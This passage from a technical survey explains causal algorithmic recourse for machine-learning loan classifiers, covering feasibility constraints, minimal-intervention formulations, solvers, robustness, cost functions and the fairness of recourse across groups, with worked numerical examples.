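A natural fix is to keep the counterfactual explanation but rule out combinations of features that couldn't occur. Wachter and colleagues had already suggested calculating changes in income together with changes in career, so that the result describes a realistic world. Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019) turned this idea into a method in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*.

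Mahajan and colleagues start with someone who learns that they would have got a loan if they had a master's degree at their present age. Plenty of people of that age have a master's, so the combination looks normal in the data, but this person would be years older by the time they earned one. The researchers call a counterfactual globally feasible if it flips the decision, keeps every feature within its possible range and satisfies all the constraints that the causal model implies. It is also locally feasible if it suits the particular person, who may, for instance, be unable to leave their city for family reasons.

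Their method changes how the search measures distance. A feature with no causes in the model counts as before, by how far it moves from its original value. For a feature v that has causes, the distance is

> Dist(xᵥ′, f(values of v's causes in the counterfactual))

where f gives the value that the causal model predicts. The original value of v drops out. If the counterfactual salary is $85,000, for example, the search prefers a balance close to what people with that salary would have.

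When f is unknown, the method can use rougher rules, such as a penalty for any decrease in age. A third version learns from people who mark proposed counterfactuals as feasible or infeasible.

Mahajan and colleagues tested their methods on a standard dataset of adults' incomes, which they filtered so that older people tended to earn less. They required that age never decrease, and that any increase in education come with an increase in age. They compared their methods with an existing one that keeps its counterfactuals close to typical data. All the methods flipped the prediction almost every time, but only around 40% of the existing method's counterfactuals met the requirements, which is good evidence that a change can resemble the data and still be impossible. The new methods did better. The version that learns from feedback satisfied the age requirement nearly 80% of the time after 100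 labels, which came from a programmed rule rather than a real user.

The printed examples are less encouraging as advice. One person in the data was a single 41-year-old man with some college education and a blue-collar job, whose race was listed as "Other". Two of the new methods together produced six counterfactuals for him. All six make him three to six years older, and five give him a higher qualification, so they respect the constraint. But all six also make him white and married. The existing method did not change his race or marital status, but it gave him a master's degree without allowing any time to study, and in one case also made him a year younger.

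A designer could easily add a rule against changing race, but other problems are harder to fix. Karimi and colleagues pointed out that the method has no abduction step, so it isn't clear how it carries over what is particular to a person. For example, at a salary of $85,000, the loan applicant would have $28,000 in savings, but the method would penalize that amount for differing from the average saver's $25,500.

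The two groups also disagree about what changing a feature involves. Mahajan and colleagues don't use ordinary interventions, because they think people can rarely cut a feature off from its causes. Someone can't choose any rent they like, for example, because their income limits what they can pay. Karimi and colleagues replied that penalizing every departure from the predicted value discourages people from acting on any feature that has causes. The search will then tend to change features without causes, which are often things like birthplace, age and sex.

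The rent example is convincing, but the method also penalizes depositing $5,000, which is an ordinary thing to do, because the new balance is unusual for the salary. The penalty discourages such a change but doesn't forbid it. If a dollar counts equally for salary and balance, the nearest approved point for the loan applicant is still a balance of $30,000, because the lender gives the balance so much weight. Mahajan and colleagues also let the analyst exempt features that a person can set freely.

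Even a perfect version of the method would return only a description of a person, but the applicant needs to know what to do. Karimi and colleagues call an end point plausible if it is believable and an action feasible if someone can carry it out. If many people resemble the applicant in every way except that they have a better credit score, then the better score is plausible, but setting it directly is not a feasible action.

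An end point also gives a misleading idea of the effort needed to reach it. After a raise, the loan applicant has $10,000 more in salary and $3,000 more in savings. These look like two separate tasks, and a distance measure would count both, but the $3,000 follows from the raise and the applicant's existing habits. In *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, the effort assigned to an action therefore depends only on changes to the causes, not on their effects. By this measure, the nearest end point may not take the least effort to reach, so Karimi and colleagues search over actions instead of end points.

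## Calculating an action's effects and finding the cheapest action

An adviser has to calculate where each action would leave the person, then find the least costly one that gets them approved. Karimi and colleagues formulated this as a single problem in 2020 and called it recourse through minimal interventions. Their formulation assumes that the adviser knows the whole causal model, both the graph and the equations.

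### The minimal-intervention problem

An action sets one or more features to new values. Write I for the set of features the person acts on, xᵢ for the present value of feature i, and δᵢ for the change the person makes to it. The action is then

> A = do(Xᵢ = xᵢ + δᵢ for every i in I)

and the problem is to

> minimise cost(A; x) subject to h(xᴬ) ≠ h(x), xᴬ = Sᴬ(S⁻¹(x)), A ∈ F and xᴬ ∈ P

Here x is the person's present features and h is the lender's decision, so the first condition requires the decision to flip. S is the full set of structural equations, which turn background factors into features. S⁻¹ runs them backwards to recover this person's background factors (the abduction step). Sᴬ is the same equations after the action has replaced some of them. Applying Sᴬ to those background factors gives xᴬ, the person's structural counterfactual. F is the set of actions the person could carry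 out, and P is an optional set of plausible end points, such as profiles that resemble people in the data.

Where Ustun and colleagues required the classifier to approve x + a, the causal version requires it to approve xᴬ, which includes the downstream changes. In their demonstrations, Karimi and colleagues used the cost

> cost(A; x) = Σ |δᵢ| / Rᵢ, summed over the features in I

where Rᵢ is the range of feature i. Downstream changes add nothing to the sum.

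The method requires invertible equations so that S⁻¹ gives a single answer. Karimi and colleagues also assume no hidden confounding. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) still starts from essentially the same formulation and adds limits on what each individual can do.

### How the other features move

In an additive noise model, each feature is a function of its parents plus a background factor:

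> xᵢ = fᵢ(parents of i) + uᵢ

Rearranging gives uᵢ = xᵢ − fᵢ(parents of i). The background factor stays the same after the action, so a feature that the person doesn't act on takes the value

> xᵢᴬ = fᵢ(new parents) + uᵢ = xᵢ + fᵢ(new parents) − fᵢ(old parents)

A feature that the person does not act on therefore changes by the same amount as the function of its parents. If none of its parents has changed, the two function values cancel and the feature keeps its original value. A feature that the person acts on takes the value xᵢ + δᵢ, regardless of its parents' values.

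The adviser no longer needs to calculate background factors separately, because they have dropped out. Constants drop out too, so adding $1,000 to everybody's savings in the equation would not change the predicted effect of a raise.

Karimi and colleagues worked through a graph with four features, which they also used for an experiment on a dataset of German credit applicants. Gender and age affect the amount of credit, and the amount of credit affects how long the customer takes to repay it:

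> gender → credit ← age, and credit → duration

One applicant in the data was a 32-year-old man with $1,938 of credit over 24 months. Suppose that each year of age adds $20 to the credit and each $400 of credit adds a month to the repayment period. The first figure is invented, and the second matches the one result the paper prints. The calculation follows the order of the graph, so a feature's parents have their final values before the feature is updated.

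| Action | Age | Credit | Duration in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | $1,938 | 24 |
| Wait a year | 33 | $1,958 | 24.05 |
| Borrow $800 less | 32 | $1,138 | 22 |
| Wait a year and borrow $800 less | 33 | $1,138 | 22 |
| Wait six years | 38 | $2,058 | 24.3 |

Waiting changes the credit amount, which in turn changes the duration. Borrowing less also changes the duration, but it doesn't affect the man's age because the causal graph has no arrow from credit to age. If he does both, waiting no longer adds $20 to the credit amount, because he has set that amount himself.

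The method also works for other invertible equations, but the formula and the answers change. Suppose the loan applicant's background factor multiplied the savings instead of adding to them. Their balance is a third of their salary, so it would still be a third after a raise. A salary of $85,000 would then bring a balance of about $28,333 instead of $28,000, and a raise of $9,375 would be enough to get the loan.

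### Choosing which features to act on

The search must choose both the set I of features to act on and the size of each change. Choosing the set is harder because acting on a feature stops its causes from affecting it. Even a change of zero holds the feature in place, whereas a feature left alone can still change when its causes do.

The loan applicant has two features, so there are four sets of features to consider. Suppose the spread of salaries in the lender's data is four times that of balances, so the cost formula weights a $4 raise the same as a $1 deposit.

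| Features acted on | Cheapest action that gets the loan | Cost, in deposit dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | – |
| Salary | Raise of $10,000 | 2,500 |
| Balance | Deposit of $5,000 | 5,000 |
| Both | Deposit of $5,000, with the salary held at $75,000 | 5,000 |

Acting on both features is no better than making a deposit alone. Once the applicant sets the balance directly, a raise no longer increases it, so each extra dollar of salary adds $1 to the score instead of $2.50. Separately setting the salary to $85,000 and the balance to $28,000 would give the same values the raise alone would produce, but it would cost 5,500, more than twice as much as the raise.

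The cheapest action also depends on the cost function. If it weighted a dollar of salary and a dollar of balance equally, the cheapest action would be the $5,000 deposit, and the causal method would give the same advice as the counterfactual explanation.

If a person can act on k features, there are 2ᵏ sets of features to consider, because each feature is either in the set or out of it. Ten features give 1,024 sets and twenty give more than a million. Each set needs its own search over values.

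### Solvers

The simplest way to search is to try every combination of values on a grid. Von Kügelgen and colleagues did this in their fairness study, using 15 evenly spaced values for each feature and searching every set of features. Each feature then has 16 options, including leaving it unchanged, so k features have 16ᵏ combinations. The three actionable features in some of their models give 4,096 combinations, which a computer can check easily, but ten features would give about 1.1 trillion. A grid can also miss the cheapest action, which may fall between two grid points.

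For the demonstrations, Karimi and colleagues extended MACE, a program that finds nearest counterfactual explanations. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) introduced the program. MACE translates the classifier into a logical formula. For a decision tree, the formula lists the conditions along each path from the root to a leaf. A second formula limits how far an input can be from the person's features. An off-the-shelf solver then either finds an input that satisfies both formulas or proves that none exists.

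MACE finds the nearest input by repeatedly halving the interval in which the answer must lie. If the loan applicant's raise is limited to $16,000, the search would first test whether any raise of up to $8,000 is enough, and find that none is. It would then find that some raise of up to $12,000 is enough, as is some raise of up to $10,000, but that none of up to $9,000 is. The smallest sufficient raise therefore lies between $9,000 and $10,000. MACE scales distances to run from 0 to 1, so about ten steps bring it within a thousandth of the optimum. It also returns a lower limit on the distance, below which it has proved that no solution exists.

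MACE can search for actions if one adds the update rule to its formulas and measures the cost of the action instead of the distance to the end point. With its guarantee, a refused applicant can be told with confidence that no action with a much lower cost would work, provided the causal model is right. The drawback is speed, because MACE's running time depends directly on the logic solver. The neural networks in its experiments had only two layers of ten units.

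Integer programming is another exact approach. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (2021) uses a yes-or-no variable for each possible value of each actionable feature, with at most one "yes" per feature. It minimises total cost while requiring the action to succeed with at least a chosen probability. The number of constraints grows linearly with the number of actionable features, but integer programs can still take a long time to solve.

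Gradient methods are faster but don't guarantee finding the cheapest action. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) considered different sets of features in parallel. For each set, their procedure adjusts the values step by step to lower the sum of the action's cost and a penalty for falling short of approval. It raises the penalty for as long as the action falls short. This requires a classifier whose score varies smoothly, which excludes decision trees, and it doesn't reduce the number of feature sets. Later work trains a model to propose actions, so that each new person doesn't need a separate search.

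*RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 recourse methods and described the same trade-off. Logic-based and integer methods can guarantee an optimal answer but may take exponentially longer on large problems. Gradient methods are fast but can produce unrealistic inputs or miss answers that exist. On data about criminal defendants, the gradient method of Wachter and colleagues found a successful change for everyone in the sample when the classifier was linear, but for only 74% when it was a small neural network. Several other methods succeeded for everyone on that network. None of the 27 methods solves the minimal-intervention problem, so the benchmark gives only indirect evidence of how causal solvers would compare.

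### No room for error

The cheapest action usually does just enough to get a person approved. The $10,000 raise puts the loan applicant exactly at the threshold, so the lender would refuse them if their balance were one dollar lower than expected.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, proved that this is a general problem. Their theorem assumes an additive noise model, a strictly convex cost that rises with the size of the change, and that anyone who can make a change can also make a smaller version of it. Under these conditions, for any margin, however small, there is a person within that margin of the applicant for whom the applicant's cheapest action fails. If the action worked for everyone sufficiently similar, a slightly smaller action would also get the applicant approved at a lower cost, so the original action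 wouldn't be the cheapest.

The remedy is to find an action that works for anyone whose features are within a chosen distance of the applicant's, which requires a larger change. If the applicant's balance might be up to $500 lower than recorded, their score might be up to $2,500 lower, and they would need a raise of $11,000 instead of $10,000.

### Is the causal answer always cheaper?

Karimi and colleagues claimed that their method never recommends a more costly action than a counterfactual explanation does. Proposition 4.1 of their paper considers an action taken from a counterfactual explanation, and assumes that the person can carry it out and that it "achieves recourse". It concludes that

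> cost(A*; x) ≤ cost(A_CFE; x)

where A* is the solution to the minimal-intervention problem and A_CFE is the action taken from the explanation. The proof takes one sentence. Both actions are feasible, and A* is the cheapest, so A_CFE can't cost less.

The trouble is that A* is only the cheapest among actions that work after their effects have spread to the other features. The proposition doesn't require this of A_CFE. It defines "achieves recourse" as the classifier approving the features described in the explanation, and the classifier always approves those, because that is how the search chose them. What the proof needs is for the classifier to approve the features that the person would really have after acting. (If there are plausibility constraints, those features have to satisfy them as well.)

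The difference matters in the income and expenditure example from Plečko and colleagues. Suppose the applicant can act only on income and spends half of every extra unit they earn. The recommended rise of 0.5 then fails, and they need a rise of 1. The lender would still approve the features in the explanation, so the condition in the proposition holds as written. Yet the causal answer costs twice as much, and the older advice costs less only because the rise it recommends is too small to get the applicant approved.

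The proposition would hold if the person could keep every other feature at its old value. They would then end up exactly where the explanation says, so A_CFE would be one of the actions from which A* is chosen. Karimi and colleagues' definition of these actions permits this. But the cost formula would assign no cost to keeping the applicant's spending at 0.5 on a higher income, an omission that Karimi and colleagues themselves criticised in earlier methods.

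With the corrected condition, the proposition is true but limited. When the older advice works, the causal method finds an action of equal or lower cost, but when the older advice fails, the causal method may recommend more effort or find that no action is enough. Average cost is therefore a good measure of a recourse method only if one also counts how often its advice fails.

### The 2020 demonstrations

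Karimi and colleagues tested the idea on simulated loan data and on the German credit data. They presented the results as illustrations because they knew of no earlier method that guaranteed recourse when features affect each other.

The simulated data came from the loan applicant's model, with salaries averaging $100,000. Under the paper's cost formula, the $5,000 deposit recommended by the counterfactual explanation had about twice the cost of the $10,000 raise, even though the deposit would leave the applicant's features closer to their present values. That ratio depends on how widely salaries and balances varied in the simulation. The raise has a lower cost whenever the spread of salaries, in dollars, is more than twice that of balances. The ratio is therefore weak evidence about whether a real person would find it easier to get the raise than to save $5,000.

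In the German credit experiment, the classifier predicted whether a customer was a bad risk. Karimi and colleagues treated gender as fixed, let age increase but not decrease, and let people choose how much to borrow. People couldn't change the repayment period directly, but borrowing less could change it.

The classifier rated one customer, a 32-year-old man, as risky. Under the counterfactual explanation, he would have to wait six years. Under the causal method, he would wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten his repayment period from 24 months to 22. By the paper's formula, this would take 42% less effort.

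The 42% comes from a formula that counts a year of waiting as equal to about $320 less credit. Someone who needs the full $1,938 for a repair might weigh the two differently, but most people would presumably still prefer this advice to waiting until they are 38.

The approval seems to depend on the repayment period being two months shorter, as the causal model predicts. If the classifier would have approved the man at 33 with $1,138 over 24 months, the search for a counterfactual explanation should have found that combination, since it is a much smaller change than waiting six years, but the search did not find it.

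Karimi and colleagues then compared the two kinds of advice for 50 people whom the classifier had rated as risky. The older advice cost 39% ± 24% more on average when the classifier was a logistic regression, and 65% ± 8% more when it was a decision tree. (These percentages take the causal method as the baseline. On that basis, the six-year wait cost the man about 70% more.)

They don't report how many of the older recommendations would have worked once their effects had spread to other features. In their model, for example, waiting six years changes the amount of credit, so the man wouldn't end up with exactly the features the explanation describes. Any failures among the 50 could be cheap actions, like the rise in income that was too small. Leaving those out might make the causal method's advantage larger, but we can't tell from the published averages.

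### Success inside a fitted model

In the simulation, Karimi and colleagues knew the savings equation because they had written it. For the German data, they assumed the graph and estimated the equations by fitting a linear regression of each feature on its parents. They used those equations both to choose the actions and to calculate their effects, and nobody took the advice and applied again. The experiment therefore shows how much effort the method would save if the fitted equations were correct, but it couldn't have detected errors in them.

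People in the data who borrow $800 less may tend to repay two months sooner, but a bank could offer the 32-year-old the smaller loan over the usual 24 months. If the reasoning above is right, the classifier would then refuse him, even though he had waited a year and agreed to borrow less.

The loan applicant faces a similar risk. Suppose they will save 20% of any raise, but the adviser believes they will save 30%. A salary of $85,000 would bring their balance to $27,000 and their score to $220,000, so the lender would refuse them. They would need a raise of $12,500 to be approved. A deposit of $5,000 would work at either savings rate, because nothing else in the model depends on the balance. The causal method saves the applicant effort by counting on a downstream change, but the applicant bears the loss if that change is smaller than predicted.

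Karimi and colleagues called this reliance on the true causal model the main limitation of their method. They also argued that treating features as if each could be changed without affecting the others is itself a causal assumption, and usually a worse one. That seems fair, but it only shows that an estimated model is likely to be an improvement, not that its advice will work. Plečko and colleagues consider a fully specified model too demanding a requirement for most practical uses, though researchers still often start from one. For example, *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), which studies how lenders should respond when people act on advice, assumes access to a structural causal model and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work.

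## What a person can do and what it costs

Finding the lowest-cost action requires a list of actions the person can take and the cost of each. Most of the hand-worked examples so far set a single feature to a chosen value. In real life, people deposit money, change jobs or go back to college, and one of these actions can change several features or leave the person's old habits in place.

### Adding to savings while still saving

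Suppose the loan applicant borrows money from family and puts it in the bank. Karimi and colleagues point out that the applicant will presumably keep saving 30% of their salary, and that it would be unwise to advise them to stop. A hard intervention, the only kind considered so far, can't represent this because it replaces the savings equation with a fixed balance. An additive intervention keeps the equation and adds an amount to its result.

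In an additive noise model, a feature that the person acts on additively takes the value

> xᵢᴬ = xᵢ + δᵢ + fᵢ(new parents) − fᵢ(old parents)

whereas a hard intervention gives just xᵢ + δᵢ. The two agree if none of the feature's causes has changed. A $5,000 deposit on its own gets the applicant the loan either way.

They differ when the applicant does two things at once. Suppose the employer won't offer a raise above $5,000, and the applicant also deposits $2,500.

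| Type of intervention on the balance | Salary | Balance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | $80,000 | $27,500 | $217,500 |
| Additive | $80,000 | $29,000 | $225,000 |

The additive calculation includes the $1,500 that the applicant saves from the raise, which brings the plan up to the approval threshold. At the earlier cost ratio, where a $4 raise costs the same as a $1 deposit, this plan costs 3,750. With hard interventions, the same raise would require a $4,000 deposit, for a total cost of 5,250. A search restricted to hard interventions would therefore return a $5,000 deposit and no raise.

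Some actions are hard interventions. A greenhouse stops a rice paddy's altitude from affecting its temperature, and when a limb is amputated because of a tumour, whatever caused the tumour can't undo the amputation. Other actions can only be additive. A patient with diabetes who takes insulin raises the level of insulin in their blood but can't switch off the body's own regulation of it. Karimi and colleagues let the analyst decide which type suits each feature before the search begins.

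Additive interventions also make the search easier. Adding zero to a feature is the same as not acting on it, whereas a hard intervention holds the feature in place even when it leaves the value unchanged. With additive interventions, the search therefore doesn't have to consider every set of features separately. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* also shows that if the equations are linear, the effects of several additive actions sum. For the loan applicant, each dollar of raise adds $2.50 to the score and each dollar deposited adds $5, whatever else they do. Most later work, including that of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues and the 2026 study of individual constraints described below, still uses hard interventions.

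### Actions that move several features

Barocas and colleagues pointed out that changing jobs affects both income and length of employment. Moving a rice paddy changes its altitude, sunlight and rainfall. Karimi and colleagues call actions that change several features at once "fat-hand" or non-atomic interventions, and leave them for later work.

Such an action can be treated as a package of changes that the person accepts or rejects as a whole. In the earlier example, the new job would be "+$25,000 of income and −24 months of employment". But a formula that measures effort by summing the size of every change would count the loss of 24 months of employment as effort, even though it takes none.

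Another way is to make the job a variable, with arrows to income and length of employment. The cost is then assigned to finding the job, and the changes in income and length of employment follow from it. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* treats a change of job this way and adds no cost for the resulting change in salary. But someone has to supply the equations for the job's effects, and a lender can't learn what a typical job change does from records that show only each applicant's current income and months of employment.

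### What can change and what people can change

If features are independently manipulable, a feature changes only when someone acts on it, so a feature that nobody can act on cannot change. When features affect each other, a feature can also change because another one did. For example, nobody can set their own credit score, but it may rise when their savings do. Karimi and colleagues therefore divide features into immutable ones, such as race; ones that can change but that nobody can act on directly, such as a credit score; and actionable ones, such as a bank balance.

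*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* applies this division to data on real credit applicants. Age and number of dependents are immutable. Income, the number of real-estate loans, the number of credit lines and the share of available credit in use are actionable. The debt ratio and the counts of late payments can change only when their causes change.

Actionable features can come with conditions. Someone on a temporary visa may be unable to apply for credit. A patient may need to bring their blood pressure under control with medication before they can have heart surgery. Karimi and colleagues write the surgery condition as a constraint on the patient's final state, which ensures that the plan includes the medication but not that the patient takes it first.

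For a credit score, forbidding direct action is enough. For an immutable feature, Karimi and colleagues also forbid action on any of its direct or indirect causes. Otherwise, acting on a cause could change the supposedly immutable feature through the equations, and the search could count that change towards approval. Their example is that if race is immutable, birthplace must be too. This assumes that birthplace causes race, which is questionable, and nobody can change their birthplace anyway, so the example doesn't really test the rule.

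A record of whether the applicant missed a payment last year is a better test of the rule. Suppose the graph has an arrow from income to missed payments. Without the rule, the model would predict that a raise now could erase last year's missed payment, and the applicant might work for a raise that doesn't get them the loan. The rule prevents this by excluding changes to income, but then the applicant isn't told that a raise could help in other ways, such as by increasing their savings.

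Both answers are wrong because the graph has a single "income" for both years. If last year's income and this year's are separate features, only last year's affects the old record. The rule then correctly holds last year's income fixed but lets this year's change. So the rule prevents impossible promises, but it can also rule out good advice when the graph doesn't separate features by date.

### Pricing an action

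Most methods measure effort as a distance. *The Importance of Time in Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Beretta and Cinquini, 2023) reports that the most common choice is an ℓp norm, a family that includes the sum of absolute changes and ordinary straight-line distance. Researchers accept this choice mainly because it is hard to improve on without knowing more about the person.

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* gives the example of two people who each need to earn $700 more a month. One earns $8,000 and the other $1,200, so the increase is about 9% for one and 58% for the other, but a distance gives both the same cost. Ustun and colleagues used percentiles instead:

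> cost = |P(new value) − P(old value)|

where P is the share of the population at or below a value. This charges people according to how many others they have to overtake. But it still costs as much to fall from the 60th percentile to the 50th as to climb back, and in most cases losing income is much easier than gaining it.

The effort one action takes can also depend on another. For example, a degree makes it easier to get a better-paid job. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) represents this with a graph whose nodes represent the effort of changing each feature. An arrow from education to salary in this graph means that a degree changes the effort needed to get a raise, whereas in a causal graph it would mean that a degree changes the salary itself.

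Causal recourse usually assigns no cost to downstream changes. That makes sense for the loan applicant's extra $3,000 of savings, but other downstream changes can be unwelcome. A winemaker who prunes the vines to get better grapes also gets fewer of them, and a cost formula that counts only the pruning ignores the lost harvest.

If the aim is to raise the winemaker's profit, the lost harvest at least counts against the target. A lender's classifier lacks this safeguard because it scores what predicts repayment, which may differ from what is good for the applicant. For example, the predicted repayment period for the 32-year-old in the German credit data fell from 24 months to 22. On a loan of $1,138, that raises his monthly payment, before interest, from about $47 to $52. The formula adds nothing for the shorter period, even though he has to pay more each month. A second job that takes up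 someone's evenings could be a much greater burden, and the model may have no feature that measures that lost time.

One could add a term for harm:

> total cost = effort of the action + Σ wⱼ · (unwelcome change in feature j)

where wⱼ is how much the person minds. But the analyst would need to know which changes are unwelcome. If someone's spending goes up after a raise, they may have moved somewhere nicer, or their landlord may have put up the rent. The equations would look the same in both cases, so somebody has to ask.

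### Asking people what they can do

*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* proposes asking before the search starts. In the simplest version, people sort the features into those they can and can't act on. They can also rank the ones they can act on, or rate how hard each would be. A hard constraint removes a feature from that person's search, and a soft constraint makes it more expensive:

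> cost for person u = Σ wᵤᵢ · cost of changing feature i

with a larger wᵤᵢ for features that the person finds harder to change.

The researchers used randomly drawn constraints, rather than real preferences, for applicants in a simulated loan dataset with seven features, four of them actionable (income, savings, loan amount and loan duration). They tested a grid search and iCARMA, a set of neural networks trained to propose actions quickly. The grid search was given the true equations and limited to plausible end points, meaning profiles at least as probable in the data as the applicant's original one. iCARMA encouraged plausibility but did not require it.

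| Features each person can act on | Grid search finds a plausible action that works | iCARMA's action works | iCARMA's end point is plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

Most of the fall in the grid search's coverage comes from the plausibility requirement. When the researchers dropped it, the search found an action for 99.4% of people with two usable features and 87.6% of people with one. Most people with few options could therefore still get approved, but only by ending up with an unusual profile. That is a problem if the profile is out of reach, but it may be unusual only because the person paid off a loan very quickly.

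People with the tightest constraints probably face higher costs, although the study concludes that hard constraints have little effect on cost. The grid search's average cost rises only from 0.057 to 0.077 as the number of usable features falls from four to one, but these averages cover only people for whom the search found an action. It found one for fewer than a quarter of people with one usable feature. Without the plausibility requirement, the average for people with one usable feature is 0.135.

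Soft constraints, for which people ranked all four features, were less restrictive and left the grid search's coverage at 95.9%. The share of people it told to change their least preferred feature fell from 61% to between 39% and 49%, depending on how steeply the penalty rose down the ranking. For iCARMA, that share fell from 85% to under 5%, though its end points became less plausible. People can't use a ranking to mark a change as impossible, so some of those told to change their last choice may be unable to do it.

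On the real credit data, iCARMA's success rate fell from 88% to about 75% when each person could use only a random selection of the four actionable features. This result deserves less weight because the researchers didn't know the true equations and used the cost graph from De Toni and colleagues, whose arrows describe how costs affect each other, as their causal graph.

The study assumes that people report their constraints truthfully, because a false answer would only get them worse advice. That seems reasonable as long as the answers affect nothing else. If a government offered help to people with few options, as the researchers suggest, some people would have a reason to exaggerate their constraints.

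### Equal distance, unequal cost

Costs can also differ systematically between groups. In their fairness study, von Kügelgen and colleagues compared groups by the cost of causal recourse instead of Gupta and colleagues' average distance from approval. Their group criterion is

> group unfairness = the largest difference between any two groups in the average cost for refused members

and recourse is fair to groups if this is zero.

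To see how this differs from equal distance, suppose that people in group A save 30 cents of each extra dollar they earn, while people in group B save 10 cents because more of them support relatives. One applicant from each group has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000. Both are $25,000 short of the lender's threshold, so they are equally far from it by any distance measure. But each extra dollar of salary adds $2.50 to the group A applicant's score and only $1.50 to the group B applicant's, so they need raises of $10,000 and about $16,667. At the earlier prices, these raises cost 2,500 and 4,167, both still less than the cost of a $5,000 deposit. If these two applicants are typical of refused people in their groups, the gap between the groups is zero in distance and 1,667 in cost.

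The individual criterion compares each person with the person they would have been in another group, with the same background factors:

> individual unfairness = the largest value of |cost for the person − cost for their counterfactual twin|

The applicant from group B has a background factor of 25,000 − 0.1 × 75,000 = $17,500. In group A, with the same salary, this person would have had 0.3 × 75,000 + 17,500 = $40,000 in the bank and a score of $275,000. The lender would have approved them at no cost, so the difference in cost is the full 4,167. The two applicants have the same salary and savings, but the one from group B had to save unusually hard to reach that balance.

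Group averages can match even when individuals are treated unfairly. Von Kügelgen and colleagues constructed a case in which both groups have the same approval rate and the same average cost of recourse, yet every person would have received the opposite decision if they had belonged to the other group.

Fair predictions also don't guarantee fair recourse. In another of their examples, two groups have the same average income, but incomes vary twice as widely in one of them. The lender approves everyone above the average, which is half of each group, and every decision is correct, so the predictions pass several standard tests of fairness. But the refused people in the more varied group are on average twice as far below the cutoff as those in the other group.

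### What the fairness experiments found

Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained classifiers on simulated data in which a group attribute affects some features and the features affect each other. These are the results for one type of classifier on one of the linear datasets:

| Information the classifier uses | Accuracy | Gap in distance | Group gap in cost | Largest individual gap in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
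| Everything, including group | 89.5% | 1.18 | 0.44 | 2.11 |
| Everything, trained to equalise distance | 66.8% | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Only features that group does not affect | 67.4% | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Those features, plus background factors of the rest | 89.6% | 1.07 | 0.70 | 0 |

The zeros follow from a theorem. If the classifier uses only features that group membership doesn't affect, a person and their twin have the same inputs and need the same action. Background factors meet this condition, and using them restores the lost accuracy. But the classifier in the last row has a larger group gap than the ordinary one, so individual fairness doesn't guarantee group fairness. Its accuracy is also a best case, since the researchers gave it the true background factors, which a real lender would have to infer.

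Another drawback of that classifier is that, for any feature affected by group, it uses only the feature's background factor, which the model treats as fixed. If group affects salary, for example, getting a raise can't help anyone get approved. This is fair by the individual criterion because it applies equally to everyone, but it is little use to a refused applicant.

The theorem also assumes that a person and their twin could take the same actions at the same cost. This assumption fails if, for instance, a group faces discrimination in hiring. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* simulated such a failure. Race had no effect on any feature, but 90% of white applicants and only 5% of non-white applicants received constraints that made them more likely to be able to change their income and savings. Gaps in cost and plausibility appeared between the races, and non-white women fared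 worst. Because the researchers built the inequality into the simulation, the result shows only that an audit could miss such inequality if it ignores people's constraints.

For a more realistic case, von Kügelgen and colleagues used the Adult dataset of census records, with a causal graph from earlier work and a classifier that ignored sex, age and nationality. They examined ten people the classifier had refused from each of eight groups. The widest gap in distance was between older American men and older non-American women, but the widest gap in cost was between older American women and older non-American women. The worst individual case was an older non-American woman who worked 25 hours a week. Her lowest-cost action was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67. If she had been an American man, her lowest-cost action would have been to get a professional degree and work in the private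 sector, at a cost of 5.5.

The 67 is 92 minus 25, because the formula counts each weekly hour as one unit, while it counts several levels of education together as only about five. Few people would agree that a professional degree takes less effort than working six more hours a week. The difference in the advice is striking, but the size of the gap between the numbers mostly reflects the units.

### Who gets refused in the first place

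These measures average only over people who were refused. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, object that this leaves out how often each group needs recourse. Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, and the lender refuses 100 people in one and 500 in the other. If each refused person faces a cost of 10, the averages are equal, but the cost per member is 1 in one group and 5 in the other. When they accounted for this difference in the linear simulated data from von Kügelgen and colleagues, they found a substantial gap between groups that a classifier had appeared to treat about equally.

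Barrainkua and colleagues give special weight to people whom the lender refused but who would have repaid. A group's "social burden" is the average cost for those people multiplied by the share of the group's qualified members who are refused. Their training method, MISOB, gives qualified people more weight when a refusal would burden them more. On the Adult data, in one comparison by race, the burden on the worst-off group fell from 1.28 to 0.79 and accuracy rose slightly. The gap between groups grew from 0.01 to 0.16, but only because some groups gained more than others. They argue convincingly that this is better than equal burdens at a higher level. But they measured cost as plain distance, so their results leave out downstream changes.

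Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that groups should be equally able to understand and act on explanations, and note that no existing measure captures this. Two people could face the same calculated cost even if only one of them can understand the explanation.

### Changing the world instead of the classifier

In the example with unequal spreads of income, the lender could make recourse perfectly fair only by approving everyone or refusing everyone. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest changing people's circumstances instead, which they call a societal intervention. In an earlier version of the paper, they give the example of research grants that depend on years of experience since the PhD, where the selection process can allow for maternity leave. They also question whether a bank should bear the whole cost of inequalities in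 wider society.

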